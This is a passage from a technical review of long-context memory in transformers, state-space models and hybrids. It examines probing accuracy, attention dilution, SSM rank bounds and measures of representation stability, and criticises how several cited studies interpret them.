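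In *Forgetting Curve*, Xinyu Liu and colleagues (2024) measured memory without training a decoder. They compared how accurately a model predicts the tokens of a passage when the same passage appears earlier in the input with its accuracy after unrelated text. The second score measures how well the model can guess, so any advantage over it must come from the earlier copy. Plotting both scores against length gives a forgetting curve. The results supported methods for extending the context of transformers but raised doubts about how far back recurrent models and SSMs can remember. Unlike the reconstruction scores, this comparison controls for guessing, but it still depends on the model's ability to use what it has stored. A model that retained the passage but could not find the right place in it would appear to have forgotten it.

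### What reaches the last token

A transformer with a full cache can't forget in this sense, so any capacity limit must lie in how attention moves information from the cache to the last token. The last token's hidden state has enough room for the answer. In Pythia-2.8B, it has 2,560 numbers, or about 41,000 bits at 16-bit precision, and identifying one of fifty positions takes 5.6 bits.

Attention weights add up to one, so every additional token competes for a share. Suppose the query matches the target token with a score 5 points higher than that of every other token. The target's weight is then

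$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. It comes to 33% at 300 tokens and 7% at 2,000, although the target's key and value are still in the cache, exactly as before. To keep the weight at 33%, the lead would have to grow from 5 to 6.9. A trained model might manage that easily when the match is exact and fail when many tokens look relevant.

The 2025 results fit this explanation. As inputs grew from 300 to 2,000 tokens, the accuracy of a probe on Pythia-2.8B's final layer fell from 94.4% to 90.5% on key-value retrieval and from 97.5% to 47.4% on the document test. At a given length, the cache is the same size in both tests, but the target is harder to find in the document test because the distractors also look relevant to the question. In key-value retrieval, the query repeats one of the random keys exactly. The comparison doesn't prove that attention caused the drop,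 because the final layer may have lost the position after an earlier layer had found it.

In the 2026 revision, Hoang and colleagues prove that an attention head has no fixed limit on the number of tokens it can tell apart. Their construction places the keys at different angles on a circle and gives each query the same angle as its target. If the query vectors are long enough, nearly all of the weight goes to the right key, however many there are. As the number of keys grows, they get closer together, so the queries must be longer. Five evenly spaced keys are 72 degrees apart. Fifty are 7.2 degrees apart, and the queries must be almost 90 times as long to give the target the same lead over its neighbors. Real attention heads have many more than two dimensions, which leaves more room between keys, but the proof does not show that a model would learn such an arrangement.

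An SSM layer is more restricted. The revision derives a limit for Mamba-2 from the weights $T_{t,j}$ given above. Choose any position $m$ in the input and consider only how tokens up to $m$ affect tokens after it. The product of surviving fractions splits at $m$, which gives

$$T_{t,j} = l_t \cdot r_j, \qquad l_t = \Big(\prod_{u=m+1}^{t} a_u\Big)c_t, \qquad r_j = \Big(\prod_{u=j+1}^{m} a_u\Big)\Delta_j b_j$$

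Both $l_t$ and $r_j$ are vectors with $N$ entries, where $N$ is the number of state coordinates per channel. The matrix of weights from earlier to later tokens therefore has rank at most $N$, meaning that all its rows are weighted sums of the same $N$ or fewer rows. With two state coordinates, for example, no choice of weights lets three later tokens each read a different one of three earlier tokens and nothing from the other two.

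This matters for retrieval because the layer has to fix $r_j$ before the query arrives, so the query can change only $l_t$. To read any one of $n$ pairs without interference from the others, the layer needs $n$ independent vectors $r_j$, which requires $n \le N$. Mamba-2 has 128 state coordinates, enough for a list of 35 pairs if each pair needs only one. The same argument applies to a single channel of the original Mamba, which has 16 coordinates.

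A layer can store more than $N$ pairs if some interference is acceptable. If it writes fifty pairs in random directions, the overlap between any two is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of full strength, and the other 49 together contribute about $\sqrt{49/N}$ times as much as the pair being read. That is 1.75 times as much with 16 coordinates and 0.62 times with 128. It can therefore become hard to read one pair cleanly when the list takes up about 1% of the bits in the state.

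The rank bound applies to a single head, which is a group of 64 channels in Mamba2-2.7B, and treats $a$, $b$ and $c$ as fixed even though they depend on the input. Hoang and colleagues also derive a bound for a whole layer that includes this dependence. It limits the number of independent ways small changes to earlier tokens can affect later ones. For Mamba2-2.7B, which has 80 heads per layer, this limit is about 671,000. A model with many heads and layers can combine several imperfect reads, so the limit of 128 for one head does not set a maximum number of pairs for the whole model.

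To distinguish lost information from a failure to read it, one could train two flexible probes on the same prompts, one on the full recurrent state after the query and one on the last token's hidden state. If only the probe on the recurrent state found the target, the model would have retained the information without delivering it to the last token. If both failed despite plenty of training data, the information would more likely have been lost from the state. In a transformer, a flexible probe on the cache could do the search itself, so a more informative test would be to increase the attention weight on the target pair and check whether a probe can then read the position from the last token's hidden state.

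## How smoothness and drift are measured, and what they miss

In the 2025 version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues also based their case for a capacity limit on two scores for how much hidden states change from layer to layer. These scores moved little as prompts grew, while probing accuracy fell sharply. They took this to mean that the representations had stayed stable, so the drop must have come from limited capacity rather than instability. That inference depends on whether the scores would have risen if the representations had become unstable.

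Hidden states can differ across depth, between successive layers for the same token; along the sequence, between tokens at the same layer; and between input lengths, when the model encodes the same fact differently in short and long prompts. The 2025 scores measure only change across depth, although accuracy drops between short and long inputs.

### Change across depth

Take one coordinate of one token's hidden state. Let $u_0$ be its value in the input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and $u_1, \ldots, u_L$ its values after each of the $L$ layers. The smoothness score, Sm, measures how far each value lies from the midpoint between its neighbors. The stability score, St, is the standard deviation of the values. The 2026 revision calls almost the same quantities local and global variation:

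$$a(u) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\left|u_l - \frac{u_{l-1}+u_{l+1}}{2}\right|, \qquad b(u) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}(u_l-\bar{u})^2}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the values. Averaging $a$ and $b$ over every coordinate of every token in a prompt gives $V_{\text{loc}}$ and $V_{\text{glob}}$, and the variation ratio is $\rho = V_{\text{loc}}/V_{\text{glob}}$. The 2025 formulas count the layers slightly differently, but this makes little difference in a model with dozens of layers. A lower Sm or St means a steadier path, despite the names.

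A model with four layers gives five values per coordinate. On the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, every middle value is halfway between its neighbors, so the local variation and ρ are both zero. The path 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 has the same values in a different order, so its global variation is the same. But its middle values lie 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 from the midpoints of their neighbors, an average of 1.17, so ρ is 0.82.

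| Path of one coordinate | Local variation | Global variation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 0, 20, 10, 30, 40 | 11.67 | 14.14 | 0.82 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.49 |
| 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

The distance from a midpoint equals half the difference between two consecutive steps. Local variation therefore measures how much the steps differ, whatever their size. A coordinate that rises by 1,000 at every layer has zero local variation but large global variation. The revision proves that ρ lies between 0 and $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. A zigzag such as 1, −3, 4, −3, 1 reaches the maximum.

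Sm and St depend on the size of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten, as in the path 0, 20, 10, 30, 40, multiplies both scores by ten, but a probe could divide its weights by ten and make exactly the same predictions. Activation sizes differ greatly between models, so a lower Sm in one model than in another may only reflect smaller activations, not steadier ones.

The revision's measurements on news articles suggest how large this effect can be. Mamba2-2.7B has a local variation of 1.32, twelve times Mamba-2.8B's 0.11. Their global variations differ almost as much, at 8.94 and 0.83. Dividing local by global variation removes nearly all of the difference, giving 0.15 for Mamba2-2.7B and 0.13 for Mamba-2.8B. In the 2025 version, Hoang and colleagues suggested that Mamba2-2.7B had high scores because its larger recurrent state made its representations more variable, but larger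 activations would explain the scores just as well.

Comparing one model with itself at two input lengths is safer, but activation size can also change with length. If activations shrank by 10% on long prompts while their relative variation grew by 11%, Sm would stay almost the same.

The ratio ρ solves the problem of size but still depends on the number of layers. As a reference, Hoang and colleagues consider a coordinate that takes an independent random step at each layer. The ratio of its expected local variation to its expected global variation is at least

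$$\sqrt{\frac{6(L+1)}{\pi L(L+2)}}$$

which is 0.24 for 32 layers and 0.17 for 64. A longer random walk spreads further from its average while its steps stay the same size. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers and Mamba-2.8B has 64, so Mamba would have the lower ρ even if both models moved at random.

Many models rescale the hidden state once more after the final layer, and this can also have a large effect on ρ because the revision includes the rescaled vector in the path. If rescaling changed the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, ρ would rise from 0 to 0.49, even though the layers themselves had made even steps.

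The value of ρ also depends on how changes are averaged and whether the average token vector is subtracted. In a check on key-value retrieval prompts, Mamba2-1.3B's ρ was 58% of that of GPT-Neo-1.3B, a transformer. When Hoang and colleagues used root mean squares, which give more weight to large changes, the figure rose to 82%. They then subtracted the average token vector at each layer, and on the one prompt they tested this way, Mamba2's ρ was higher than GPT-Neo's (0.980 versus 0.949). Part of the original difference therefore came from a component shared by all the tokens.

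### Change along the sequence

Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers*, measured how hidden states change from token to token. For one layer, with $h_t$ the hidden state at token $t$ and $h_0$ the one at the start, they define velocity and drift:

$$v_t = \|h_t - h_{t-1}\|, \qquad d_t = \|h_t - h_0\|$$

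Velocity is the distance between the hidden states of neighboring tokens, and drift is the distance from the hidden state of the first token. Windowed variance is the variance of the hidden states within a sliding window of 50 tokens. Velocity can be high while drift stays limited, as when a hidden state jumps back and forth between two points. A hidden state that moves slowly in a constant direction eventually drifts far, even though its velocity is low.

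Koledoye and colleagues tested a Mamba and a LLaMA-style transformer, each with eight layers and about 50 million parameters. The input was four therapy sessions between a therapist and two clients, written by GPT-4.5. They used untrained, randomly initialized models because they were studying computational and representational efficiency rather than task performance.

Over about 1,850 tokens, Mamba had a mean velocity of 0.42 and a drift of 12.8 at the last token. Velocity was highest in the middle layers, with 0.49 in layer 4 compared with 0.31 in layer 1 and 0.36 in layer 8. Drift grew more slowly than the number of tokens, which Koledoye and colleagues interpret as the model becoming stable "as the therapeutic alliance forms".

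A model with random weights has not learned anything about therapy. Slowing drift also has a simpler explanation, since even random movement would be expected to produce drift that grows more slowly than the number of tokens. At a velocity of 0.42 units per step, a straight path of 1,850 steps would end about 780 units from its start, but a path of steps in random directions would end only about 18 units away. It is also hard to judge the effect of length from a single final drift, without figures for several input lengths.

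Koledoye and colleagues trained no probe to recover a fact from the prompt, so their study cannot connect drift to probing accuracy. They give no value for the windowed variance, and for the transformer they report attention patterns instead of velocity or drift. They also tested whether hidden states reveal shifts in the conversation, by splitting each session into four parts and measuring the cosine distance between the average hidden states of neighboring parts. Mamba scored 0.78 and the transformer 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, but the four sessions provide only twelve comparisons.

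Velocity and drift were introduced as measures of Mamba's recurrent state, but they are computed from the hidden states that each layer passes on. Even a correct measurement of drift therefore would not show whether the recurrent state still held information from the beginning of the session.

More generally, velocity and drift don't distinguish unstable representations from ordinary differences between tokens. Neighboring tokens are usually different words, so their hidden states should differ. The first token is also an unusual reference point because it has no context before it. A large drift may mean that the model has changed how it encodes a fact, or only that the last token is a different word in a different sentence.

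### The same token after a different context

An older method avoids this problem by keeping the token the same and changing the text before it. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, shuffled the tokens in a long stretch of text and compared the hidden states of the tokens that followed it with their hidden states after the original text. Their score is called anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity (ACCS):

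$$\text{ACCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(h_i, h_i') - A$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the hidden states of the same token after the original and the shuffled text, and $m$ is the number of such pairs. The baseline $A$ is the average cosine between the hidden states of different tokens, which is needed because in some models all hidden states point in similar directions. A cosine of 0.95 indicates that shuffling had little effect if different tokens have an average cosine of 0.30, but not if their average is 0.99.

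A high ACCS means the order of the earlier text made little difference. Sun and Hsieh trained six models of about 0.5 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on books. They shuffled more and more of the text, working forward from the start. In the recurrent models, the score hardly changed until the shuffled part neared the tokens being compared, which suggests that these models relied mostly on nearby text. In the hybrids, the score declined gradually.

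A low score does not always mean that a model uses distant text well. A transformer with rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode token positions, scored low on inputs longer than those it saw in training, mainly because its hidden states had all become more alike, which raised the baseline. Sun and Hsieh attribute the low scores to noise from the distant text.

Varying one setting of the position encoding in more than 40 steps produced some models that predicted text equally well. These models still differed greatly in how strongly distant text affected their hidden states and in how well they retrieved inserted facts. Equal performance on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that two models represent a long input in the same way.

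ACCS depends on the whole vector, so it can miss the loss of a single fact. Suppose the part of a hidden state that encodes the answer's position accounts for 1% of the state's squared length. Replacing that part with an unrelated vector of the same length would lower the cosine only from 1 to 0.99, but a probe could no longer locate the answer.

### Relations among the tokens in a layer

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Hoang and colleagues used in 2025 alongside Sm and St, compares two layers by the similarities among their tokens. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the hidden states of the same tokens at two layers, with one row per token and the mean of each column subtracted. In its linear form,

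$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA equals 1 when one layer is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and it falls when tokens that were similar in one layer are no longer similar in the other. Sm and St, in contrast, can rise when a layer only rotates its representation. Such a rotation need not affect a probe trained at that layer, because the probe can rotate its weights in the same way. CKA is mostly sensitive to the directions in which tokens differ most. A direction with a tenth of the variance of another counts for only a hundredth as much.

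Effective rank measures how many directions the tokens of one prompt spread over. Its starting point is the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of hidden states, which give the strength of each of a set of perpendicular directions:

$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If their strengths are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.2. A falling effective rank shows that the tokens are concentrating in fewer directions.

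Inter-token similarity is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of pairs of tokens in the same layer. Researchers use it to detect oversmoothing, in which the hidden states of different tokens become nearly alike. Inter-token similarity can stay almost constant while the effective rank falls sharply. In Mamba2-1.3B on news articles, the effective rank fell from 42% of its possible maximum at layer 19 to 17% at the output, but inter-token similarity fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. When tokens have one dominant direction in common, their cosine similarity is high whether or not the weaker directions remain.

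The revision measures inter-token similarity by averaging the hidden states at each position over all test prompts and then comparing the averages. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single prompt, including which pair its query refers to.

None of these measures depends on the label the probe has to predict. On key-value retrieval, the final layers of Mamba2-2.7B and its hybrid counterpart Mamba2Attn-2.7B kept 10.0% and 11.7% of their peak effective rank. The probe's accuracy was 55.1% on the first model and 90.8% on the second. That gap is too large to attribute to so small a difference in rank, although Hoang and colleagues measured effective rank and probing accuracy on separate sets of inputs, so the two cannot be compared prompt by prompt.

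### Averages over coordinates and tokens

Sm and St weight every coordinate equally, although the probe may need only a few, so the average can hide a large change in a coordinate that carries the answer. For example, the hidden states of Pythia-2.8B have 2,560 coordinates. If all of them vary equally across the layers and one doubles its variation, the average rises by 1/2,560, or about 0.04%. The model's Sm on prompts of 2,000 tokens was 0.280 in the 2025 version, so it would rise by about 0.0001, too little to appear in a table with three decimals.

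A probe's answer may depend on several directions, each a combination of many coordinates. If a linear probe for eleven positions drew all its information from ten coordinates, doubling the variation of all ten would raise the average variation across all coordinates by 0.4%.

The scores also average over every token, but the probe reads only the last one, so the longer the prompt, the less the scores depend on the vector the probe reads. If the last token's variation doubled in every coordinate and the other tokens stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.33% on a 300-token prompt and by 0.025% on a 4,000-token prompt. A single coordinate of the last token in a 2,000-token prompt makes up about one five-millionth of the average.

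Conversely, both scores could rise without any effect on accuracy if the 2,550 coordinates that the probe doesn't use became much more variable.

A more relevant score would use only the last token and the directions that separate the probe's labels. For a trained probe, these are the differences between its rows of weights. One could project the token's hidden state at each layer onto these directions, then calculate local and global variation. Probes trained at different layers may use different directions, so the score would show how well one particular encoding persists across layers, and a change in it would not mean that the model had lost the answer.

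### Task directions and general drift

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured the change in a task-relevant direction separately from the change in the hidden states as a whole. The experiment compared the small transformer Qwen3-0.6B before and after reinforcement learning on math problems, using 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions chosen to be similar in length.

At each layer, Nabi subtracted the average hidden state of the factual prompts from that of the reasoning prompts. The result, $d$, is a direction that distinguishes the two groups. Direction stability is the cosine between the directions in the two versions of the model, and general drift ignores the labels:

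$$\text{stability} = \cos(d^{\text{before}}, d^{\text{after}}), \qquad \text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(h_i^{\text{before}}, h_i^{\text{after}})$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts. The two measures can give opposite results. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state causes a large drift but leaves $d$ exactly as it was. Reversing only a component that distinguishes the groups and makes up 1% of each hidden state's squared length gives a drift of just 0.02, while the direction turns around completely and its stability is −1.

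In Nabi's experiment, both changed considerably. Direction stability averaged 0.45 across the layers, as did the cosine between the weights of linear probes trained separately on each version. General drift reached 0.51 at the final layer. The probes still distinguished reasoning from factual prompts almost perfectly, scoring 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5. A newly trained probe could still recover the information, although the direction that encoded it had changed.

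However, the task was very easy. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored 0.99, so the hidden states could lose a lot of information before the probe's score fell. With 400 examples and 1,024 coordinates, many directions can separate the groups perfectly. Two probes trained on different halves of the prompts might have different directions even for the same version of the model, so the cosine between them would be a useful baseline for the 0.45.

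An old direction may still be useful when its cosine with the new one is 0.45. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, while the old direction still captures 45% of the distance between the new group averages. Whether that is enough to classify a prompt depends on how much the prompts within each group vary along the old direction.

Nabi compares two stages of training, but the same calculation could compare two input lengths. A researcher could take a list of pairs, add filler to make a longer version, and compute the direction that separates early targets from late ones in each. The cosine between the two directions would measure how much the direction changes with length. Sm and St can miss this change because they don't compare hidden states from different prompts. For example, if a coordinate followed the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 on short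 prompts and 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 on long ones, each score would be the same for both lengths, but a probe trained on the coordinate's final value in short prompts would read it with the wrong sign in long ones.

A probe trained on the long prompts could learn the reversed sign, but it would still lose accuracy if the encoding varied more from one long prompt to the next. Suppose that early and late targets form two bell-shaped groups along one direction, with averages four standard deviations apart. The best threshold is right 97.7% of the time. If the spread within each group doubles and the averages stay in place, accuracy falls to 84.1%. Every prompt could still follow a straight path across the layers, so its smoothness score would be zero in both cases, even though the endpoints vary more.

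### What a flat score rules out

A flat Sm makes a general increase in jaggedness unlikely. If most coordinates of most tokens had followed paths twice as uneven on long prompts, with activations of similar size, Sm would have roughly doubled. A flat St makes it unlikely that hidden states moved much further across the layers on long prompts. But flat scores don't rule out a change in a few directions or at the last token, a different encoding on long prompts, or greater variation between prompts with the same answer.

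Steadiness is not evidence of a capacity limit either, since a contracting recurrent state can also produce it.

The 2025 scores also changed more than they seem to when set beside the fall in accuracy. Mamba-2.8B's Sm rose about 10%, from 0.173 on 300 tokens to 0.190 on 4,000. If all 2,560 coordinates varied equally at first, doubling the variation of about 250 of them would produce the same increase. By comparison, a linear probe that distinguishes fifty positions uses at most 49 directions.

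## Where the answer stays readable in transformers, recurrent models and hybrids

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hoang and colleagues compare architectures instead of input lengths. They probed six transformers, nine SSMs and six hybrids on prompts with either 35 key-value pairs (11 target positions) or 13 documents (7 target positions). Because each test used only one prompt size, the results can't confirm or refute the drop in accuracy between 300 and 4,000 tokens, but they offer another way to test the two explanations. Probes should be more accurate on models with more memory if a lack of memory makes answers hard to read, and on models with more stable representations if instability is the cause.

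For key-value retrieval, Hoang and colleagues made 2,000 lists of random identifiers and one prompt for each list and target position, 22,000 in total. That total implies eleven positions, but they report only eight (1, 5, 10 and so on up to 35). They trained the probes on 70% of the lists, used 10% to choose the best weights and tested the probes on the other 20%, then repeated this with different splits, five in all.

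Hoang and colleagues don't report how many tokens their prompts contain, so it is hard to be sure that every prompt stays within each model's training length. The models trained on the Pile were trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The transformer GPT-Neo has a learned vector for each of 2,048 positions and cannot process a longer prompt, so its prompts must fit unless Hoang and colleagues shortened them. Pythia and Mamba split text into tokens differently from GPT-Neo, so a prompt that fits GPT-Neo could be slightly too long for them. No prompt is likely to go far beyond the training length.

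### Accuracy by architecture and position

The table below gives average probing accuracy in percent. "Best layer" is the accuracy at the layer where each model's probe did best, and "middle" is the accuracy at that same layer when the target is in the middle of the prompt. The averages leave out Qwen2.5-32B, which is four times as large as the next-largest model.

| Test | Architecture | Best layer | Middle | Final layer |
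|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | Transformers | 94.2 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Key-value retrieval | SSMs | 65.0 | 40.7 | 49.5 |
| Key-value retrieval | Hybrids | 99.0 | 98.2 | 92.9 |
| Documents | Transformers | 68.2 | 51.7 | 40.9 |
| Documents | SSMs | 43.1 | 15.2 | 28.9 |
| Documents | Hybrids | 60.1 | 43.2 | 40.4 |

When the target is the last item, all three families average over 90% on both tests, except the hybrids on documents, which average 87.5%. The SSMs fall behind mainly on targets in the middle.

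Most of the transformers don't have this weakness on key-value retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B and both Pythia models score at least 99.3% over all positions, so each would still get more than 92% of middle targets right even if all its errors were there. The transformer average on middle targets is 88.2%, so the two GPT-Neo models must average only about 70% to 76% on them.

On the document test, probe accuracy for the SSMs is 15.2% when the answer is in the middle, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing. But accuracy at a single position also depends on any bias in the probe's predictions. A probe with no information that always predicted the last document would score 100% when the answer was there and 0% elsewhere. Some of the high accuracy at the end of the prompt could therefore come from a bias toward the last document, which a table of the probe's wrong answers would show.

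The SSMs' average probe accuracy over all positions is well above chance, so their hidden states contain some information about the answer's location. A probe that always correctly identified two of the seven positions and chose at random among the other five would score 42.9%, almost the same as the SSMs' 43.1%.

### Why a weak middle matters for a capacity limit

The list has 35 pairs regardless of the target's position, so the model always has the same amount to remember. Limited memory alone cannot explain why a model would keep the last pair and lose the eighteenth, because the model could instead store every pair a little less precisely. A capacity explanation also has to include what determines which pairs the model keeps.

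Hoang and colleagues found that the gap between SSMs and transformers is concentrated in the middle of the input. If the gap came from old tokens fading, the first pair should be the hardest to find, because it has had the longest time to fade.

One reason may be that not every part of a recurrent state fades at the same rate. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, measured this in Falcon Mamba 7B, an SSM. For each channel, they multiplied the fractions that survive each step between the first token and the end of the text:

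$$M^{(i)} = \prod_{t=2}^{T} \bar{A}^{(i)}_t$$

This gives one number for each coordinate of the channel's state. A channel counted as long-term memory if more than 70% of its coordinates had a product of at least 0.7, meaning that at least 70% of the first token's contribution remained. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

To test whether the model used its long-term channels, Airlangga and colleagues gave it lists of 8 to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked for the last word of one fact. Accuracy was high for facts at the beginning and end of the list and lower in the middle. They then set the surviving fraction to zero at the first fact, but only in the long-term channels of the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply, but it hardly changed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly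 chosen channels.

They also inserted random tokens between the list and the question. Accuracy fell at every position, but most for the most recent facts. This makes sense if the long-term channels preserve the first facts while the most recent ones depend on channels that fade quickly.

Another result is difficult to explain by the size of the state. The test had two versions, one in which every fact used the same verb and one in which the verbs varied. A list with one repeated verb contains less information, so it should be easier to store, yet the model recalled facts in the middle of these lists less well. Facts that share a verb are more alike and therefore easier to confuse, and only the name in the question helps the model find the right one. When the verbs vary, the verb helps too. Airlangga and colleagues propose that repetition also makes Mamba forget faster, through the input-dependent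 setting that controls both forgetting and writing.

The other experiment initialized the recurrent state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of zeros. Recall of items in the middle of the list improved, although the state was the same size.

These tests scored the model's answers, so they do not show whether a probe could have found the missing facts. They are still evidence against the idea that the middle is hard to recall because the state is physically full. The limit could still be learned, since training may have led the model to use its long-term channels mostly for the beginning of a text.

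### Steadier paths and worse probes

Hoang and colleagues found that, on average, the SSMs have steadier paths across their layers than the transformers (a variation ratio, ρ, of 0.208 against 0.252) but much less accurate probes. The instability explanation predicts the opposite, that models with steadier paths should give more accurate probes.

Part of that difference in ρ comes from depth, because deeper models tend to have lower ρ. Among models with 24 layers, the SSMs are still steadier, with ρ from 0.244 to 0.263, compared with 0.289 and 0.324 for the two transformers.

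Steadiness is also a poor guide to accuracy within each family. RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet are both 24-layer SSMs with almost the same ρ (0.257 and 0.263), but their best probes score 85.4% and 45.5% on key-value retrieval. Among the hybrids, Mamba2Attn has a ρ of 0.140 and RecurrentGemma has 0.318, but both have a layer where the probe is right more than 99% of the time.

Given these comparisons, uneven change across depth is unlikely to be the main reason SSM probes do worse. The cause could still be a change in the few directions that the probe uses, or a different encoding on longer inputs.

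Effective rank, the number of directions over which a prompt's tokens spread, is no more reliable a guide to which layers have a readable answer. Hoang and colleagues correlated it with probing accuracy across the layers of each model. In Mamba2-2.7B, layers with higher effective rank tended to have higher probing accuracy on documents (a correlation of +0.95) but somewhat lower accuracy on key-value retrieval (−0.34).

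*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the hidden states of Mamba models vary fairly evenly in many directions, whereas those of transformers vary mostly along one. In Jamba2, a hybrid of the two, each attention layer makes the main direction more dominant, and the Mamba layers after it gradually undo the change.

The more uneven shape could matter for probing if it left less room for information. To test this, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained small networks called autoencoders to compress a hidden state into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. They replaced the original state with the reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction changed. At the same level of compression, the change was very similar in Mamba and Pythia at every layer except Mamba's last, where the prediction changed much more.

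They also trained probes to recover facts from sentences, such as a person's occupation, while restricting the probes to a small number of directions:

$$W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times m}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the hidden state, $m$ is the number of possible answers and $r$ is the number of directions the probe can use. With the same $r$, probes on the two architectures reached similar accuracy. Removing the directions of greatest variation also reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both, so the transformers' dominant direction did not hold most of the factual information.

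In this experiment, the probe read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. For the sentence "Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is a fixed-point theorem in topology", that token was "topology", so the model did not have to remember anything from far back. Probes do about equally well on both architectures when the information is local, but the SSMs fall behind in Hoang and colleagues' tests, where the information comes from much earlier in the prompt. This suggests that the problem is how information from earlier in the prompt reaches the last token, not how well an SSM's hidden state can represent it.

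### Adding attention or enlarging the state

Comparisons between whole families are difficult to interpret because the models also had different training. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training new models on the same data, with only the architecture varied. The closest they come to such a comparison is with four models of similar size that all learned from the Pile and split text into tokens in the same way:

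| Model | Layers | ρ | Pairs, best layer | Pairs, final layer | Documents, best layer | Documents, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.239 | 99.8% | 85.9% | 63.9% | 45.1% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | 0.133 | 70.7% | 47.1% | 46.5% | 32.8% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 64 | 0.148 | 79.8% | 55.1% | 44.6% | 30.0% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | 64 | 0.140 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 39.4% |

Mamba2Attn is Mamba2 with attention in 6 of its 64 layers. On key-value retrieval, its final-layer probe is 36 percentage points more accurate than Mamba2's. The two models have almost the same ρ, so ρ predicts this difference no better than effective rank does.

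The six attention layers give the model a cache that grows with the prompt and allow it to search that cache after the query arrives. The comparison alone cannot show whether the extra memory or the better search is responsible. But a single layer of the older Mamba-2.8B already has far more room than the 35 pairs need, so the search is the more likely reason.

The gain is smaller on documents, at 14 points for the best layer and 9 for the final layer. Attention can reach every passage but may still give the most weight to a plausible distractor.

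If attention does the searching, probe accuracy should rise sharply at the attention layers. In Mamba2Attn, the largest gain on key-value retrieval, 16 points, comes at an attention layer (layer 19), and accuracy peaks at another (layer 37). However, the average gain did not differ significantly between its attention and recurrent layers. In Zamba2, another hybrid, layers with attention raised accuracy by 15.3 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the other layers. This difference was statistically significant, but the layers with attention also contain a Mamba-2 component, which may account for part of the gain.

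RecurrentGemma is an exception because its largest gain, 57.8 points, comes at a recurrent layer. That layer may have retrieved the answer itself, or it may only have made readable an answer that an earlier attention layer had already brought to the last token. One could test this by switching off the earlier attention layers and checking whether the gain remains.

Once attention has delivered the answer's position, it still has to survive the recurrent layers that follow. Hoang and colleagues prove a condition for this. They compare two runs of the model, one with a given attention layer's update and one without it. Let $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ be the difference between the hidden states of the two runs just after that layer and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ the difference several layers later. If the update from each later layer $l$ differs between the runs by at most a fraction $s_l < 1$ of the difference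 entering that layer, then

$$\prod_l (1-s_l) \;\le\; \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{out}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{in}}\|} \;\le\; \prod_l (1+s_l)$$

Mamba2Attn has seven more layers after its last attention layer. If $s_l$ were 0.1 in each of them, at least 48% of the difference would remain at the end. The proof concerns only the size of the difference, but a linear probe also needs the differences for the eleven positions to stay distinct.

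Enlarging the recurrent state has a smaller effect. Mamba-2's state is eight times as large as Mamba's. At the best layer, Mamba-2 does better on key-value retrieval, by 9 points with about 2.8 billion parameters and 8 points with about 1.4 billion, but worse on documents, by less than 2 points at both sizes.

If the extra state reduces interference between pairs, we would expect it to improve only key-value retrieval. With documents, keeping the items apart may matter less than judging which one is relevant.

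The two architectures also differ in how their states fade: in Mamba, each coordinate of the state can fade at its own rate, while in Mamba-2 all the coordinates in a head share one rate. Sharing a rate could make it harder to keep a few coordinates for long-term memory and may cancel some of the benefit of a larger state. In the 2025 version of the study, the larger Mamba-2 model was less accurate than Mamba-2.8B on both tests at 4,000 tokens, so its advantage on 35 pairs may not carry over to longer prompts.

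Making the whole model bigger helped more than switching from Mamba to Mamba-2. Increasing Mamba from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters raised its best score on key-value retrieval by 12 points, and a similar increase in size raised Mamba-2's by 13. Larger models have more layers and wider hidden states, which give them more recurrent memory in total but also more opportunities to find the right pair and pass it on.

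### From the best layer to the output

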